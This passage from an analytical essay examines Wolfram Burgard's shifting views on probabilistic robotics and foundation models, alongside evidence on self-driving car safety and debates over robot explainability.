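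| Waymo | Waymo, no driver | 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, against human crash rates adjusted for where the cars drove | 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 95% fewer with serious injuries |
| Tesla | FSD, driver watching | North American customers, against manually driven Teslas with active safety features | 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road |
| RDW | FSD, driver watching | Count over about 24 million kilometers in the Netherlands, with no comparison group | No "relevant incidents" |

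The IIHS study is the most independent of these, though it relies on mileage that Waymo published voluntarily. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes, which human drivers rarely report. The three researchers therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes met that standard. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 76% lower than that of humans in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few data.

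Waymo's own comparison instead corrects the human injury figures for unreported crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) also mentions a comparison based on insurance claims that found substantial reductions. These methods have different weaknesses, but their results agree in direction, so Waymo's cars probably crash less than human drivers on the city streets they serve.

The Tesla figures are weaker evidence because they measure the network and the supervising driver together, so they cannot show how safe the network would be alone. Tesla cautions that its fleet comparison does not control for weather, traffic density or time of day, and that drivers may choose when to switch the system on. The Dutch count of zero incidents over 24 million kilometers rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 8 million kilometers, and fatal crashes are much rarer than that even with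 ordinary drivers.

None of this isolates the effect of explicit models. Waymo's cars also have laser scanners, radar and detailed maps, and operate only in certain areas. Finding out what the safety layer contributes would require comparing the same cars on the same roads with and without it. The Waymo figures show that a system with large learned parts can be reliable when it also has explicit checks. This is compatible with the roadmap's recommendation but doesn't prove that the checks are necessary.

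### Does a good robot need to explain itself?

Burgard's interview and the roadmap seem to conflict on explainability. In the roadmap, Billard and colleagues call it "not optional but essential" for building trust, preventing misuse and deciding who is responsible for an accident. A year earlier, in the interview, Tian asked Burgard about the risk of household robots whose networks nobody can interpret. He agreed that explainability was an issue, but said that a robot that outperforms humans might not need to explain its actions.

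Tian asked whether the same applied to self-driving cars. Burgard replied that explanations would be a significant advantage, and compared them to those of a tennis coach who can say why a move works. But he said research shows that people often explain themselves inaccurately, so perhaps the standard for robots need not be so high. He also warned that a foundation model's account of a robot's action might just be a story the model had generated, though he still considered this a step toward understanding. The article gives two different wordings of his remark about standards, so the exact wording is uncertain.

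The two positions are easier to reconcile if one separates how often a robot fails from why it failed on a particular occasion. A long record can show how often Waymo's cars crash without explaining why the network turned left. Burgard's remark makes sense as an answer to whether people should use such a robot. The roadmap's points about responsibility and correction matter after a failure, when investigators cannot tell from an average crash rate whether the fault lay in a sensor, the map or the network, or whether it will happen again.

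Knowing that a robot outperforms people requires a record of its performance. The IIHS comparison covered about 50 million driverless miles, but the maker of a new kitchen robot has no such record and must persuade buyers and regulators some other way.

There is a reason to demand better explanations from robots than from people. If a driver invents an excuse for a crash, the harm is mostly limited to that driver. ETSC points out that a software fault affects every car running the same program, so it wants independent investigations like those that follow aviation incidents. The same is true of faults in household robots that share software.

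Explicit models can supply part of such an explanation. If the robot in the textbook's door example ran into a closed door, its log could show that it had calculated a 98.3% probability that the door was open, and an engineer could trace this number back to the camera's assumed error rates. The log records what the planning software used, whereas a language model might compose its explanation afterward. But if a deep network interpreted the camera image, the log shows only the network's output, not the reason for it.

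Tesla's experience supports the claim that explicit software is easier to understand. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes a talk by Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, who said the company used to prefer an explicit, modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug". But Tesla gave it up because "codifying human values was really difficult".

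Burgard raised a similar difficulty in the interview when he discussed the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm a human, and asked what "harm" means. There is no equation for it, but he suggested that a language model might judge with at least 90% accuracy whether an action would cause harm. He gave no measurement to support this figure. A household robot that checked 200 actions a day at 90% accuracy would misjudge about 20 of them, so it would also need a reliable estimate of which judgments were doubtful.

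## How has his emphasis shifted?

In 2016 Burgard's talks covered only probabilistic methods. By 2026 he was talking about robots for the home, and much of what he said concerned foundation models. Most of the evidence for this shift comes from abstracts that universities and conferences published to announce his talks, which describe what he planned to cover and may differ from what he said.

### Two kinds of talk

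The University of Edinburgh's *Probabilistic Techniques for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2016) announces a seminar Burgard gave that August. The abstract calls probabilistic approaches "one of the most powerful approaches" to important problems in mobile robotics, including perception and state estimation. Burgard planned to show how a robot can map an unknown place, and map it better by choosing where to drive. The announcement does not mention neural networks.

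His slides for a 2017 talk, *Deep Learning for Robot Perception and Navigation*, are mostly about neural networks. By the time of the Edinburgh seminar, he was already working on both probabilistic models and deep learning, and he gave separate talks about them. One of the 2017 slides describes a paper as still "to be presented at ICRA 2016", a robotics conference held that May, so Burgard or a colleague must have written that slide before the seminar. Other papers in the slides date from 2015. An undated announcement, MIT CSAIL's *Deep Learning for Robot Navigation and Perception*, also covers deep learning alone.

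The 2017 slides show why networks appealed to him. One network recognized the surface under a robot from the sound of its wheels. In a listening test, people identified the surface correctly about 25% of the time and the network 99.5%. Writing an explicit sensor model of how mowed and unmowed grass sound different would be very hard.

Another network sorted household objects into 51 categories from color and depth images. It got 91.3% right, against 89.4% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The main obstacle was that there were few labeled depth images, and most came from tidy laboratory scenes. The researchers therefore colored the depth images, with red for near and blue for far, so that a network trained on ordinary photographs could process them. They also added samples of real sensor noise during training, which raised accuracy from 79.1% to 82.1% in a separate depth-only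 test on cluttered scenes.

Probabilistic methods still appear in these slides. A robot that pours drinks, for example, tracks the rising liquid with a Kalman filter, a type of Bayes filter. But the talk later goes further than anything in the 2023 slides. Under the heading "End to End Navigation", Burgard describes the search for a method that "does not require explicit SLAM, localization and path planning procedures". A network learned by trial and error to navigate mazes using depth images, and the researchers wanted it to reuse what it learned when the goal moved or the maze changed.

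On his concluding slide in 2017, Burgard set end-to-end learning of complex tasks as the goal. The next slide contains the question "What is the Future of Probabilistic Robotics?" but no answer. He was therefore openly interested in doing without the modular stack at that time, although he organized his 2023 talk around it.

### The recurring abstract

From about 2020, Burgard repeatedly reused one abstract with small changes. An early version appears in Toyota Research Institute's *Dr. Wolfram Burgard Presents to the Ken Kennedy Institute at Rice University*. The page is undated, but he worked at the institute from 2019 to 2021. A 2022 version, titled *Probabilistic and Deep Learning Techniques for Robot Navigation and Automated Driving*, accompanied his keynote at DATE, a European conference on electronic design.

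The next known version, the World Robot Conference's *The Challenges to Realize Embodied AI/Physical AI* (2025), dates from August 2025. Embodied AI, or physical AI, perceives and acts through a body. Northwestern University's *The Challenges to Realize Embodied AI* (2026), for an April 2026 seminar, has almost the same text, as does the program of the Conference on Robot Learning, CoRL (2026), where he was a keynote speaker in November.

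| Talk | Role of the probabilistic approach | Role of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota Research Institute, 2019–2021 | A "rigorous statistical methodology" for perception and planning | Machine learning extends it, to bring "truly robust systems" closer |
| Burgard, October 2021 | The same methodology, for state estimation | As above |
| DATE, 2022 | As in 2021 | Machine learning extends it, to handle "complex and changing real-world environments" |
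| World Robot Conference, August 2025; Northwestern University, April 2026; CoRL, November 2026 | One of two approaches to combine, for "the best of both worlds" | Deep learning is the other, and foundation models help "even better" with complex and changing environments |

Every version starts from the uncertainty that imperfect sensors and actuators cause. Until 2022, Burgard put the probabilistic approach first and presented machine learning as an extension of it, but by 2025 he treated the two as equally important. He also gave foundation models the task of coping with complex and changing surroundings, which he had given to machine learning in 2022.

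Burgard did not always treat the probabilistic approach as the basis, though the versions from before 2025 might suggest that he did. In a short essay, *Train robots in the real world*, published in December 2021, two months after the talk in the table's second row, he called machine learning the "most promising path" to robots that match people at jobs such as picking items off a warehouse shelf. He does not mention probabilistic methods in the essay, but he does insist on reliability, pointing out that if a warehouse robot classifies 99.9% of items correctly, one customer in a thousand still gets the wrong one.

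In the essay, he complained that researchers trained robots on standard datasets, in simulation and in laboratories, all of which are simpler than the real world. He wanted thousands of robots to learn from practical work and share their experiences. They could then use simulation to refine what they had learned, and test it again in the real world. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to do this.

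### What he expects from foundation models

Burgard was cautious about language technology in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *A world of work with mixed robo-human teams*, an interview for the engineering company Schaeffler, Steinke (2022) asked him whether future robots would have to take their co-workers' feelings into account. Burgard replied that machines were still very far from passing the Turing test, which requires a machine to be mistaken for a human in conversation, and gave voice assistants as an example. He also said that learning rules and social norms was a major challenge for robots.

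Five months later, his 2023 slides included a way for a robot to recognize rooms with two of OpenAI's models. CLIP scores how well a caption fits an image, and GPT-3 is a language model that continues a text. The slide is only a diagram with a few words, but the method seems to work like this:

1. CLIP compares the camera image with captions of the form "Photo of a …" and ranks the objects that may be in view.
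2. The software inserts the three best matches, perhaps a stove, a sink and a kettle, into a sentence ending "Therefore, this place is most probably a…". GPT-3 completes it with possible room types.
3. CLIP compares the image with captions for those room types and ranks them.
4. To judge whether two images show the same place, the software compares their room types, stationary objects and movable objects.

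The last step explains the slide's title, "Visual Language Models for SLAM", since SLAM benefits when a robot recognizes places it has visited before. Movable objects are presumably a separate category because a chair, unlike a sink, may be somewhere else the next day. Nobody has to collect labeled pictures of the building, since both models have already learned what kitchens usually contain.

Burgard headed the next slide "First Results". It shows matches for pictures of a kitchen, an office and a meeting room but gives no success rates. The slides also don't explain how to add the scores to the map. CLIP only ranks the captions it receives, so if GPT-3's suggestions don't include "stairwell", a stairwell will get some other label. To use the ranking in a Bayes filter, someone would still have to turn it into the calibrated likelihoods that Burgard asked for at the end of the talk. He seems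 to have seen no conflict between the two approaches. His summary slide states that "Language models open a new direction in navigation", and the next line is "Decision making under uncertainty is key!"

By August 2024 he was more enthusiastic. He told Tian that large language models had opened up new possibilities and gave the impression of a certain understanding of the real world. His examples were household tasks:

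- Asked how to pick up a doll from the floor, a language model might tell the robot to find the torso, then the arms and legs, and to avoid grabbing the head.
- A robot vacuum could ask whether to clean up the thing in front of it or drive around it. The model might recommend cleaning up crumbs and avoiding jewelry.
- ChatGPT can name a specific force for picking up an egg.

He was impressed that the models do this "zero-shot", without training for the particular task. Engineers used to need complex programming and training to give a robot this kind of knowledge. He added that the models sometimes make mistakes, especially in complex calculations, but that their answers to common-sense questions are often reasonable.

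A language model can suggest a typical force for gripping an egg, which is a sensible place to start, but the right force depends on the particular egg and on how slippery the gripper is, which the model cannot measure. In the same interview, Burgard complained that robots still lacked sensors for touch and force. With such a sensor, a robot could start with the model's figure and adjust its grip as soon as the egg began to slip. This resembles a Bayes filter, with the language model supplying the initial belief and the sensor supplying the measurements, although Burgard did not make the comparison.

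When Tian asked Burgard about his future research, he said that foundation models were opening "a new dimension", in which robots could understand the world more deeply. He said these models could let robots carry out tasks "without relying entirely on traditional probabilistic robotics theory". This is his strongest known statement about moving away from that theory, but "entirely" implies that robots would still rely on it in part. In his next sentence, he said that the main challenge was to combine these technologies into a coherent system.

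### The speech of August 2026

Burgard returned to Beijing for the World Robot Conference in August 2026 and gave a speech whose title translates as "The Silent Supermarket: When Robots Become 'New Members' of the Family". The Chinese outlet DoNews (2026) published a transcript in Chinese, which apparently records an interpreter's version and contains some mistakes. For example, it uses the Chinese word for government policy where Burgard almost certainly meant a robot's policy, the learned rule it uses to choose actions. No English version is known, so his exact words are uncertain, but the main points are clear.

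He began with the move from factories to homes, where he considers humanoid robots the most promising type. Systems such as ChatGPT learned mainly from text and images, but he argued that robots need more than the internet can provide. Their foundation models must be multimodal, taking in several kinds of data, including touch.

Burgard proposed collecting the missing data from robots all over the world and putting it into one model, through what he called an internet of robots. He had asked for this kind of shared learning in his 2021 essay, but it now centers on a foundation model. He also wants robots to keep learning throughout their working lives. Developers have to retrain their models every few months, which is already difficult, and a robot that learned from each day's chores might need a new model overnight.

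Much of the speech was about how much a robot must understand to do simple tasks. To open a drawer, it must know what a drawer is, where to take hold of it and what counts as open. To clean a house, it must know what needs cleaning, what to leave alone, which tool suits which kind of dirt and where the brush is. Burgard compared single skills, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, to words that a robot has to join into sentences. A language model can write the code that links the skills. He also recommended dividing large foundation models into smaller, connected ones, partly so they can run on the robot's own hardware. If the transcript is accurate here, he still preferred to split a task into parts, although the parts he described were learned.

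Burgard contrasted grasping based on geometry with grasping based on meaning. A geometric method looks for surfaces the gripper can close on, and succeeds if the object stays in the hand. It might pick up a full cup of coffee with one finger inside the rim. Burgard wants a foundation model to work out how to hold an object from what it is and what the robot will do with it. If a cup has no handle, the robot should grip the body. He said such models had done better than older systems for grasping by meaning, but the transcript contains no figures.

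His longest example is set in the supermarket of the title, where a robot packs groceries from a conveyor belt into a bag. It has to recognize which items are hard, heavy or fragile, choose a packing order and pick each item up with the right force. The system scores possible grasps against a set of constraints. He said a robot should avoid putting an apple underneath a can, just as a person would.

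His last example was an early model that predicts what an object will feel like before the robot touches it, apparently by converting a camera image into the expected touch-sensor reading. The researchers train it on both real and simulated contacts. A robot with such a model could estimate how much force to use, and could handle objects even when its hand blocked the camera.

Burgard closed by saying that truly successful home robots would take several more years and investment in hardware and data. In 2024 he had said that a robust perception system could take more than a decade. The two estimates are for different things, so they do not show that he had become more optimistic.

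The words "probability" and "uncertainty" do not appear in the transcript. An interpreter might have dropped a technical term, but would be less likely to drop a major theme. Localization and mapping are also missing.

### A change of mind or a change of subject?

Burgard's other texts from 2026 count against reading the speech as a sign that he had given up on the probabilistic approach. Four months earlier, in the abstract for Northwestern University, he had called uncertainty the key challenge and proposed to combine probabilistic models with deep learning. The abstract for his November keynote at CoRL makes the same points, but it is weaker evidence of what he thought after the speech. CoRL posted its list of keynote speakers in May, and he may have written the abstract before August. He had also left probabilistic methods out before, in the 2021 essay, and he gave talks about them both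 before and after that essay.

It is more likely that he added foundation models to an existing program. His abstracts support this, since they keep the old premise about imperfect sensors and introduce the new models at the end. Speakers often reuse old abstracts, so the premise could have survived partly out of habit. But Burgard rewrote the sentence about the probabilistic approach in 2025, and he could easily have removed it then if he had stopped believing in the approach. He kept it but no longer gave it the leading position, which suggests a real change in how much he expects from learning.

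His subject also changed. The title of his 2016 talk refers to navigation, those from 2021 to 2023 to navigation and driving, and those since 2025 to embodied AI. Some of this depends on the audience. In January 2025 he joined a panel on industrial automation at DLD, a technology conference in Munich, and at the Beijing conference that August he gave China.Table an interview about humanoid robots, *Robotics expert* (2025). His interest in household objects was not entirely new, since his 2023 slides on navigation and driving already had a section on robots that learn where and how to handle things from recordings of people operating them freely.

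The new subject helps explain why the 2026 speech has so little in common with the textbook. Nobody has equations for what a tidy kitchen is, as they do for a robot's position, but a language model has at least been trained on many descriptions of one.

It does not explain why uncertainty is missing, since a robot that handles objects also has to deal with uncertainty. Even if the packing robot is 90% sure that a closed box contains crackers, it should put the heavy can somewhere else in case the box contains eggs.
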